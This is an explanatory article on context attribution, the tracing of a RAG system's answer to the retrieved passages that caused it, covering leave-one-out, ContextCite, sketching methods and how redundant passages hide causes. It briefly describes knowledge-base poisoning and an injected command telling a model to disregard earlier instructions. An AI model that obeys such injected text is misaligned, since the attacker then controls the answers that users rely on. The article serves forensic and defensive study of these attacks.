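# Context attribution: tracing a language model's answer to the retrieved documents behind it

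## What it means for a retrieved passage to cause an answer

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the text supplied to a language model led it to write a particular answer. The problem arises mostly in systems that retrieve a few documents and place them in the model's input with the question, such as a search engine that puts a written summary above its links, an assistant that answers staff questions from a company's manuals, or a clinical tool that works over patient records. When the answer is false or harmful, an investigator wants to know whether one of the documents caused it, and which one, because the repair depends on the cause. The operator can delete a bad document, but deleting a good one that the model misread would only make things worse.

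### How a passage reaches the model

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model stores facts in its weights during training, where they are hard to inspect or revise. Lewis and colleagues added a second store that people can read and replace. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word blocks, used a retriever to find the blocks closest to a question, and trained a language model to answer from the question and those blocks.

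*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes the now-usual form of retrieval-augmented generation and gives a small example. Before a user asks anything, software splits the documents into passages, called chunks, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. An index stores the vectors, and the indexed passages form the system's knowledge base. In the example, a user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the retriever returns the k passages whose vectors lie nearest to it, where k is three. One passage gives revenue of $8 million for 2023, another gives $10 million for 2024, and the third, which is irrelevant, gives the company's headquarters as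 Zurich. A template combines these passages, the question and an instruction to answer only from the context into a single prompt. The model writes that revenue increased by 25%.

Larger systems add steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages, including rewriting the question into one or more search queries and re-ranking the candidate passages before assembling the context. A false answer can start at any stage. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* notes that in search summaries, the retriever may fetch the wrong text, the model may mishandle the right text, or both errors may occur. Context attribution takes the retrieved passages as given and examines what the model did with them.

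In the 2020 design, the model read one document at a time, and the system added up the resulting probabilities, weighting each document by the retriever's estimate of its relevance. This made each document's influence partly visible, because Lewis and colleagues could track its share word by word. In one output, a document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated at the word "Sun", and then the shares evened out. The researchers took this to suggest that the model could finish the title from what it had learned in training. When all the passages are in one prompt, the model processes them together, so there is no such sum to inspect and their shares have to be estimated another way.

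### The probability of an answer, and ablation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the context, the question and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In roughly the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, with C for the context, Q for the question and r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the answer R:

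p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, 0.684. An answer of a hundred tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of about 0.006. Because these products become so small, researchers often work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

One can compute the probability of a finished answer without having the model write it again, by feeding the answer to the model and reading off the probability of each token. The context can differ from the one that produced the answer. Ablation uses this to measure how the probability of the original answer changes when one or more passages are removed. If the probability of a false answer falls from 0.9 to 0.05 when a certain passage is removed, the passage mattered to that answer, for that model, alongside those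 other passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the passage's tokens, though they note that a placeholder could replace them. One can also choose the size of the unit to remove, from a single word to a whole document.

The same calculation works for one statement within a longer answer, such as a single false sentence, if we hold the earlier part of the answer fixed and compute the probability of the statement that follows. But if an earlier sentence has already stated the falsehood, a later sentence that repeats it may stay probable after the responsible passage is removed, because the model can copy from its own earlier words. It is safer to score the sentence where the falsehood first appears.

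Ablation removes a passage from the context and puts nothing in its place. If the document were instead deleted from the knowledge base, the retriever would fill the gap with the next passage in its ranking, which might contain the same falsehood.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

Researchers have used the word "attribution" in two senses, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an answer because they contain its words, paraphrase it or logically imply it. This depends only on the text of the source and the answer, so the same sources would corroborate the answer if a different model had written it. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to give the answer, which requires a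 counterfactual comparison with what the model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training documents, where the comparison is with a model trained without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where the comparison takes far less compute because leaving a passage out of a prompt requires no retraining.

Corroborative and contributive methods can give different results, as a well-known error shows. In May 2024 Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president of the United States. AI Overviews, the summary that Google places above its search results, replied that there had been one, Barack Obama, and cited a chapter in an academic book. Associated Press (2024) reported that the chapter made no such claim and only referred to the false theory. A corroborative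 method should find nothing, because the chapter does not support the answer. A contributive method should identify the chapter, if the chapter led the model to its answer. The contributive result is more useful to an investigator, who can then read the passage and see what went wrong.

Outsiders could see the link beside the answer, but they could not test whether the chapter caused the answer by removing it and recomputing the answer's probability. According to MIT Technology Review, Google would not confirm that AI Overviews uses RAG. Misreading is at least a plausible explanation, since Google (2024) acknowledged a small number of cases in which the feature had misinterpreted the language on a webpage. Such errors continued after 2024. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a later test in which the system found the right tourism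 page for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but still named the wrong river.

Conversely, a passage may state the answer word for word even though the model would have given the same answer from memory. Such a passage corroborates the answer but contributes little or nothing to it.

Within contributive attribution, Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the probability of the exact wording from a change in what the answer claims. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If it would write "3,475,000 meters" without some source, the original wording has become less probable but the claim is the same. If it would write "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed. Ablation as defined above measures the change in the probability of the wording. A large fall can mean that the false answer depended on the passage, or only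 that the model would now phrase the same falsehood differently. Telling which requires generating a new answer from the reduced context.

### Sole causes, interchangeable causes and joint causes

When the context contains several passages, the answer may depend on them in more than one way. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence with two definitions from cooperative game theory. In an *existence game*, the model gives the answer if and only if at least one passage from a given set is present. In a *unanimity game*, it gives the answer if and only if every passage in the set is present. If the set contains only one passage, the two definitions are equivalent, and that passage is the sole cause. The usual example of a sole cause is the Reddit joke behind Google's advice to put glue on pizza.

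Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which either of two passages is enough to answer when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date as April 22, 2025, and the other is an injected command to disregard earlier instructions and output that same date. If either is removed, the model still has the other. In the example where the model needs both passages, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. The revenue question has the same form, because neither year's figure yields 25% by itself.

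Several retrieved passages may each be enough to produce the answer on their own. This redundancy should be expected in practice, even without an attacker, because a retriever picks passages that resemble the same question, so they tend to resemble one another. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat them as independent for this reason. *MaxShapley* (2025), which proposes a way to divide credit among the sources behind a generated search answer, starts from the observation that those sources supply both overlapping and complementary information. An attacker can also create redundancy on purpose by planting several versions of one falsehood.

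The definitions are idealised. A real model's probabilities change gradually, and a context can combine the patterns, for example when one passage is enough by itself and two others are enough together. Both definitions also imply that the model would not give the answer with an empty context, so they exclude answers it would produce from memory.

### Two worked examples

The figures in this example are illustrative. A customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a purchase. The assistant answers "90 days", but the correct answer is 30 days. The context contains only two passages, A and B.

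In the *either-is-enough* example, A is an outdated policy page that gives the limit as 90 days, and B is a forum post that repeats the old figure. In the *both-needed* example, A states that members of the shop's loyalty scheme have 90 days, and B wrongly states that every customer is now a member. The table gives the probability of the false answer for each possible context.

| Passages in the context | Either is enough | Both needed |
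|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The 0.02 in the top row comes from the model alone, because 90 days is a believable return period and a model given no passages will occasionally guess it. An investigator starts from the bottom row, with a false answer and two passages that might have caused it. The two cases look similar in that row, at 0.95 and 0.90, and only the middle rows clearly distinguish them.

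### Grading an attribution method

An attribution method scores each passage, and researchers have several ways to check whether the scores are good. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two that rely only on the model's behaviour.

The *top-k log-probability drop* is the log-probability of the original answer with the full context, minus its log-probability after removing the k passages that the method scored highest. A bigger drop means that the answer depended more on the passages the method picked. With k = 2, the drop is ln 0.95 − ln 0.02, or about 3.86, in the either-is-enough example, and ln 0.90 − ln 0.02, or about 3.81, in the both-needed example. Every method would get the same results here, because each example has only two passages and both are removed. The measure separates methods only when k is smaller than the number of passages and the methods have different passages in their top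 k.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the passages' scores together. Park and colleagues introduced it to evaluate methods that trace a model's output to its training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted it to the context. Researchers draw random ablations. For each one, they add up the scores of the remaining passages to predict the effect, then run the model to measure the actual probability of the original answer. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. It equals 1 when both rank the ablations in the same order and is near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

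The LDS depends only on order, so a method can earn a perfect LDS without distinguishing the two examples in the table. Suppose a method gives A and B the same positive score. It then predicts that the answer is least probable with no passages, more probable with either one, and most probable with both. Both columns of the table follow that order, so the method would earn a perfect LDS in each example if tested on all four possible contexts. Yet in one example a single passage produces nearly all of the increase in the answer's probability, while in the other a single passage produces almost none of it.

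Both measures work for any answer, even if its true cause is unknown, as long as someone can rerun the model and read its probabilities. But both treat the effect of ablation as the standard of truth, so they share any flaws in ablation, including its dependence on exact wording.

Precision and recall require a known true cause. Researchers create one by planting false or manipulative passages in the context, as Wang and colleagues do. Precision is the share of the passages returned by the method that were planted. Recall is the share of the planted passages that the method returns. If there are four planted passages and a method returns five, three of them correct, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. The length of the list limits both scores. For example, a method that must always return five passages cannot exceed a precision of 0.2 when only one is planted.

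These measures also treat "planted" as if it meant "caused the answer". A method loses recall if it leaves out a planted passage that the model did not use, even when it names the planted passage that the falsehood came from. It loses precision if it names a genuine passage that helped push the model towards the false answer.

The remaining measure is how often the model still gives the false answer after researchers delete the passages that the method scored highest. Wang and colleagues report the attack success rate before and after removal, along with the rate without any attack. The no-attack rate is a realistic floor, because a model will sometimes give the attacker's chosen answer without a planted passage. They count an attack as successful if that answer appears anywhere in the output. This is easy to automate but a little crude, because a reply that the limit is "not 90 days" would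 count as a success if the attacker's answer were "90 days".

To compute the survival rate, researchers need to know which answer is false, but not which passages caused it. They need a context known to be clean only for the no-attack floor. Of all these measures, the survival rate is closest to what a system's operator cares about, which is whether the false answer goes away. But it can still be misleading about how well the attribution method works. A method that named every passage would remove any answer that depended on the context, so comparisons have to fix the number of passages removed. And if an attacker has planted six interchangeable passages and the method may name only five, the false answer can survive even though all five were correct.

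## Leave-one-out: removing one passage at a time

The simplest form of ablation removes a single passage, and the resulting fall in the answer's probability is that passage's leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it with logarithms. For a passage sᵢ in the context C, with question Q and answer R:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

For the earlier example of a fall from 0.9 to 0.05, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.05, or about 2.89. A score near zero means the answer is about as probable without the passage, and a negative score means the passage was making the answer less likely. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores 0.12, while a fall from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 2.40, although both are falls of 0.1. For a short answer, the plain difference in probability is easier to read, and the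 worked examples below use it.

Leave-one-out needs no training, and each score directly measures the effect of removing one passage from the context. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the exact scores as the standard that faster methods should match.

### The cost and three shortcuts

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. Leave-one-out takes one pass with the full context and one more for each passage, so a context of ten documents needs eleven passes. Scoring individual sentences takes many more. Contexts averaged 41 and 50 sentences in two of the three question sets that Liu and colleagues used. Each pass also processes nearly the whole context, so doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the computation. AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for reducing this computation.

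A program can speed up leave-one-out by storing and reusing the model's intermediate values. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so the values it computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing the thirtieth passage therefore doesn't change the values for the first twenty-nine, and the program only has to recompute what follows. In theory this halves the computation. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with the same scores apart from rounding errors.

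Another shortcut is to score paragraphs before sentences. With ten paragraphs, for example, the program removes each one in turn, picks the two with the highest scores, and then scores only the sentences in those two. For long contexts, the speed-up approaches the number of sentences per paragraph. The method assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' separate scores. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

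Using a smaller proxy model reduces computation the most. The large model's answer stays fixed, and a small model from the same family computes how probable that answer is under each ablation. The speed-up is roughly the ratio of the two models' sizes, so replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion makes the work about nine times faster. The 8-billion model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a 1-billion model's had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from a different family did somewhat worse. A more careful variant uses the small model only to discard unpromising sentences and then scores the rest with the large one. The ten sentences that the 8-billion model scored highest included 85% of the sentences that stood out under the large model.

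The shortcuts can be combined, and the fastest combination ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Agreement with the sentences that human annotators had marked as important in HotpotQA was 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out, and agreement with the large model's own scores fell further. These 2024 results are for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Reusing stored values should also save time on any other model of the same design, but how closely small models match large ones needs to be checked again for each new family.

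### Approximating every score from a fixed number of calls

AttriBoT's shortcuts work well in tests but have no guarantee of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that has such a guarantee, under an assumption about how smoothly the model responds to the removal of passages.

They replace the choice between keeping and removing a passage with a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Turning up the dial scales down the passage's weight in the model's attention calculation, the step that combines information from different tokens. The answer's log-probability then becomes a smooth function φ of all the dials. Leave-one-out needs its value with dial i at 1 and the others at 0, and a Taylor series around the full context gives that value as a sum:

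φ(only i removed) = φ(nothing removed) + first-order term for i + second-order term for i + …

A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives the first-order terms for every passage at once. The higher-order terms are harder to compute because they have many more coefficients. Fifty passages have 2,500 second-order coefficients and 125,000 third-order ones. To avoid computing them all, Liaw and colleagues move all the dials together in a random direction, record how the first-order terms change, and repeat this for many random directions. Each measurement is a *sketch*, and averaging many sketches gives estimates of the terms that leave-one-out needs. The algorithm then finds the passages whose estimates are likely to be least accurate and computes their scores exactly.

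The assumption is *stability*. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the overall size of the order-r coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares). The function is stable if, for every positive number B and every order r,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the context. The high-order terms then shrink so fast that the first few carry nearly all the effect. For a stable function, Liaw and colleagues proved that a number of calls proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε is enough to estimate every leave-one-out score with an error proportional to ε, with high probability. The number of passages does not appear in this expression. They also proved that no method can manage with substantially fewer calls if all it can do is query the function's values and derivatives. A method that exploits the model's internal structure might.

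The guarantee is about very long contexts. With the settings used in the proof, keeping the error to at most one-sixteenth of α(4), with a 1% chance of failure, takes about 19,500 calls, each needing more compute than an ordinary forward pass. Such constants are usually pessimistic, but a system that retrieves ten documents can run leave-one-out directly in eleven passes. The sketches are more promising for scoring individual tokens in a huge prompt.

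Liaw and colleagues ran a small proof-of-concept experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve invented news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer. They identified it from its first-order term, computed its score exactly, and used eight sketches to estimate the effects of the other eleven, repeating the procedure 128 times. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. Their estimates also varied less than those of an earlier sketching method given the same number of sketches. But they did not use sketches to score the one passage that contained the answer, and no two items contained the same fact. They acknowledge that direct calculation may be faster for twelve passages.

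### Leave-one-out on the two worked examples

In the shop example, the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period is 90 days. The table gives the leave-one-out scores as differences in probability.

| | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Score of B | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Sum of the scores | 0.02 | 1.70 |
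| Fall when both are removed | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 |

When the model needs both passages to produce the false answer, leave-one-out gives both passages high scores, since removing either would nearly eliminate that answer. The scores cannot be shares of the blame, because they add up to 1.70 and the total effect is only 0.88. Each removal destroys the same joint effect, so the sum counts it twice. Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging a passage's effect over every order of adding the passages.

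When either passage alone is enough to produce the false answer, both score 0.01, and a completely irrelevant passage could easily score as much. An investigator who ranks passages by score would rule out both the outdated policy page and the forum post, and might conclude that the model had produced "90 days" from memory. Yet the policy page alone raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.94. The score is accurate, since removing only the policy page would leave the answer almost unchanged, but it would be wrong to infer that the page played no part.

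Computing the scores faster does not help, because each passage's exact score is only 0.01. Redundancy also breaks the assumption behind the group shortcut, since the two scores sum to 0.02 but removing both passages lowers the probability by 0.93. If both sentences stating the falsehood were in one paragraph, the first stage would rightly keep that paragraph, but the second stage would give each sentence a score near zero. If they were in different paragraphs, the first stage would probably discard both paragraphs.

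Liu and colleagues warn users about this and strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing the scores. This is easy for word-for-word copies but much harder for a policy page and a forum post that give the same figure in different words. The investigator also has to record which passages they merged, because every copy is still in the knowledge base.

### Evidence that copies are common and hide causes

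*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how often this happens. It studies two benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables. Each benchmark marks where the answer is, as if every fact had one location. In one case the marked location is a chart on page 7, which shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on page 7 gives the same figure, and so do a second chart and a sentence on page 34.

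Yuan and colleagues had a language model search for such copies, counting only passages that state the same value for the same thing. In the main test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents are typically about 28 pages long, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the marked location. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one, compared with 1 of 24 for tutorial slides. The other benchmark, MMDocRAG, is closer to retrieval-augmented generation because each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images selected by a retriever. For 28% of its questions, a candidate outside the marked set was enough to establish a required fact. For 52%, two or more candidates each supported the same required fact.

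These rates are probably too low. Two human reviewers rechecked 30 questions from each benchmark and found copies in 2 of the 15 that the language model had labelled as having none. Correcting for these misses would raise both rates to about a third, but a correction based on 15 questions per benchmark is imprecise.

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies of a fact affect removal. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including the marked location and a copy, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. They checked whether the answer was still correct after masking only the marked location, and after masking every known instance of the fact. Facts with no known copy served as controls.

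| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, every instance masked | Controls still correct, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, masking one location left the answer correct but masking all of them did not. A test that removes one location at a time would miss the model's dependence on the document in all these cases. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of the answers, so the loss of text does not explain the result. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose them so that a copy was always present. For InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, too many controls stayed correct to pass a check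 the researchers had set in advance, mostly because the fact was still visible somewhere in the input. That would make the measured effect smaller. The experiment used correct answers, but a false answer should likewise persist when one copy of a repeated falsehood is removed.

Copies can also distort the benchmarks used to grade attribution methods. DocAttriBench finds the "true" source of an answer by masking parts of a page one at a time, and filters out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues matched its questions to their own labels and found that it had kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with them. They did not have the filtering records, so they could show only a correlation. If the filter caused this difference, a method that fails on repeated facts would score higher on this benchmark than it should.

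Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* by deliberately duplicating text. Their proposed score, RISE, measures how much information a passage adds about the model's output once the rest of the context is known. They proved that two exact duplicates both score zero, and they consider this desirable because repeating an instruction five times should not make it look five times as important. For someone tracing a false answer, however, it is the same failure as in the either-is-enough example. Scoring both duplicates at zero also goes further than their own illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first should receive most of the credit.

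Sengupta and colleagues' experiments add less than their proof. In 20 reading-comprehension prompts for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they repeated, paraphrased or reordered text and kept the cases where the output stayed the same. They then measured how much duplication fragments the credit, where lower is better, and got 0.29 for attention scores, 0.50 for RISE and 0.73 for removal-based scores. But a breakdown elsewhere in the paper puts RISE at 0.10 or below for every type of change, so it is unclear which figure to trust. In a second test, with 30 prompts containing overlapping retrieved passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both reported measures. One of these, the splitting of credit between overlapping passages, was 0.014 for both methods and 0.84 for attention. Sengupta and colleagues count the low value as a success, but a score that gives neither passage any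 credit could also produce it.

Redundancy causes the same problem when leave-one-out is applied to AI agents instead of passages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among agents working together on a task. In one case, a reference calculation gave three agents 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. When the researchers added an identical clone of every agent, leave-one-out collapsed, because each clone could do the removed agent's work. *Cited but Unused* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why leave-one-out is poor at telling whether a claim came from a passage or from the model's memory. If the evidence is redundant, the probability falls only slightly whichever source the model used.

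### Removing copies as a group

One solution is to remove the copies together. In the either-is-enough example, removing both passages lowers the probability of "90 days" by 0.93, an effect that removing one at a time misses. But it is hard to know which passages to group, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical. A context of 50 passages has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If an attacker had planted six interchangeable passages, finding them could mean searching nearly 16 million groups of six.

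Yuan and colleagues look for copies of a fact before masking it. A model reads the location under test and writes down the fact it provides, along with the key words or numbers as printed. A search then collects other blocks of text that might contain the same fact, the model checks each one, and the program masks those that pass. On the questions with copies, this cut the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38% in three of the models. That closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every instance the researchers had labelled. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. Masking the copies had a smaller effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, where the share fell from 94% to 69%.

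The extra computation includes a model call for every candidate block, and the detector still makes mistakes. It found 55% of the pages with copies, short of the researchers' 70% target, and 68% of the pages it picked were correct. Both figures credit it with ten copies that the original labels had missed and a reviewer judged genuine. Skipping the check and masking every block that contains a key word or number removes the answer more reliably, leaving only 8–21% correct. But it covers three times the area and changes whether the answer is correct for 9.5% of the controls, against 3.3% with the check. Removing that much text may lead an investigator to mistake side effects of a damaged context for causes of the answer.

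A search for copies of a fact could also miss some interchangeable causes. In the *Andor* example, one passage gives the release date and the other is an injected command to output it. The command is enough to produce the answer, but the search might miss it because it does not establish when the season comes out.

Group removal can show that the answer depended on a fact somewhere in the context, but Yuan and colleagues point out that no pattern of masking A, B or both can reveal which copy the model actually used. The group is still usually the right unit for repairs, because an operator who wants to stop the false answer has to deal with every copy anyway. It is less useful in a dispute over whether the policy page or the forum post misled the assistant.

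One can also remove many random combinations of passages and estimate each passage's effect from the results, without first deciding which passages to group. Yuan and colleagues did this with ContextCite, using 128 random ablations per question. When a copy was present, the marked block received about a third of the score it would get as the only source, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about as much as a sole source, so the signal was split among them.

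## ContextCite: fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes about half of the passages at random, measures the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple formula that predicts these measurements from which passages are present. This formula is a surrogate model, which approximates the language model's response to ablation with less computation. Each passage's coefficient in the formula is its score. In the example where either the outdated policy page or the forum post is enough to produce the answer, some random selections remove both, so the method can detect a dependence that removing one passage at a time misses.

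### The algorithm

Let v be a list with one entry per passage, 1 if an ablation keeps the passage and 0 if it removes it. For a context of d passages, the steps are:

1. Flip a fair coin for each passage to decide whether to keep it.
2. Delete the passages that lost the toss, feed in the original answer, and read off its probability p.
3. Convert the probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat for n random ablations (32 to 256 in the original tests).
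5. Fit a linear model to the n results and report its weights as the scores.

The linear model is

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where b is the estimate for an empty context and wᵢ is the score of passage i. A weight of 2 means that keeping the passage multiplies the odds of the answer by e², or about 7.4.

Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of weights can be any number. If each of two passages alone raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.94, adding the two increases would give a predicted probability of 1.86 for both together. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, log-odds are almost identical to the log-probability.

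The fair coin makes every possible subset equally likely. Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as a version of LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, except that LIME gives more weight to ablations closer to the original input. Equal weighting helps when several passages contain the same fact, because removing only one or two passages seldom removes every copy. But removing half the sentences can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

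### Why a few ablations can be enough

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite scores every sentence using only 32 ablations. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, could not single out one set of weights, because infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit 32 measurements perfectly. ContextCite instead uses LASSO, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the fit explains the measurements with only a few sentences.

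This works if only a few passages matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result from statistics showing that the number of ablations needed then grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of passages that matter and d is the total. Doubling the length of the context therefore adds few ablations. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, so a linear model fitted well.

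To check that sparsity is common, ContextCite counted the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement, and usually found only a handful, even in long contexts. But it removed the sentences one at a time, so a fact stated in five places would have added nothing to the count. The count may therefore understate how many passages an answer depends on.

### Attributing one sentence of an answer

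To score one false sentence in a longer reply, running from token i to token j, ContextCite holds the earlier part of the answer fixed and uses the probability

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | ablated context, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

One pass over the answer gives the probability of every token, so the same ablations can be reused for every sentence. Each sentence after the first requires only another LASSO fit. Fixing the earlier text is also a drawback when one statement can be inferred from another. If a reply states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may not attribute the age to the context, because the model can infer it from the birth year already in the reply.

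Raw weights can't be compared between answers. Among the paper's randomly chosen examples, the top-scoring source has a weight of 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary and 1.82 for a short answer about a musician. Weights tend to be larger for longer generated sentences because the log-probabilities of their tokens add up. In a third example, a question about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, the top weight is 0.039. A weight that low may mean that the model could produce the answer without the article, or that many sentences in the article indicated the same party.

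### The either-is-enough example

The false answer is that customers have 90 days to return a purchase. Passage A is the outdated policy page, and passage B is the forum post. Two passages give only four possible contexts, so we can fit the linear model to all of them by ordinary least squares.

| Passages kept | Probability of "90 days" | Log-odds | Linear model's prediction | Prediction minus log-odds |
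|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.89 | −2.28 | +1.61 |
| A only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 1.14 | −1.61 |
| B only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 1.14 | −1.61 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.56 | +1.61 |

When the fit uses every subset once, a passage's weight is the average effect of adding it. Adding A to an empty context raises the log-odds by 6.64, and adding it to a context that already has B raises them by 0.19, so A's weight is 3.42. B has the same weight. ContextCite therefore identifies both passages, which leave-one-out misses because it measures only the 0.19 effect. The LASSO penalty, at the weak setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, would barely change the weights.

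However, every prediction misses by 1.61. A linear model has to give A the same effect whether or not B is present, so it cannot represent that either passage alone is enough. For one passage alone, its prediction converts to a probability of 0.76, but the true probability is 0.94.

In the both-needed example, where A gives loyalty-scheme members 90 days and B wrongly states that every customer is a member, the same calculation gives each passage a weight of 3.04. From the weights alone, an investigator could not tell that deleting a single passage would remove the false answer in this example but do almost nothing in the either-is-enough example, where the weights are 3.42. The investigator could distinguish the two examples by the linear model's errors. Its predictions for the full and empty contexts are too high in the either-is-enough example and too low, by 1.05 each, in the both-needed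 example.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated problems when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to hold out a few ablations and check the fit on them, for instance with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). But a method can have a perfect LDS in both worked examples, so LDS would not reveal the problem here. Comparing the predicted log-odds with the measured ones is a better check, and the full and empty contexts are the most useful contexts to include.

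### The 2024 evaluation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. Each TyDi QA question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, 166 sentences long on average, while CNN DailyMail consists of news articles to summarise. The researchers split each reply into sentences and scored the context separately for each one.

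The paper compared ContextCite with four other methods: leave-one-out, the total attention the model placed on each source, the size of the answer's gradient with respect to the source's tokens, and the similarity in meaning between the source and the answer. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both of the paper's measures, the top-k log-probability drop and the LDS, and more ablations improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better than the other methods in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

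The LDS favors ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to the effects of random ablations, which are what the LDS tests. The log-probability drop is a more independent measure. When only one source is removed, no method can cause a larger drop than exact leave-one-out, so any advantage over leave-one-out has to come from picking sets of three or five sources that matter together.

Scoring single words instead of sentences lowered the LDS. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an answer depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other too strongly for a linear model to capture.

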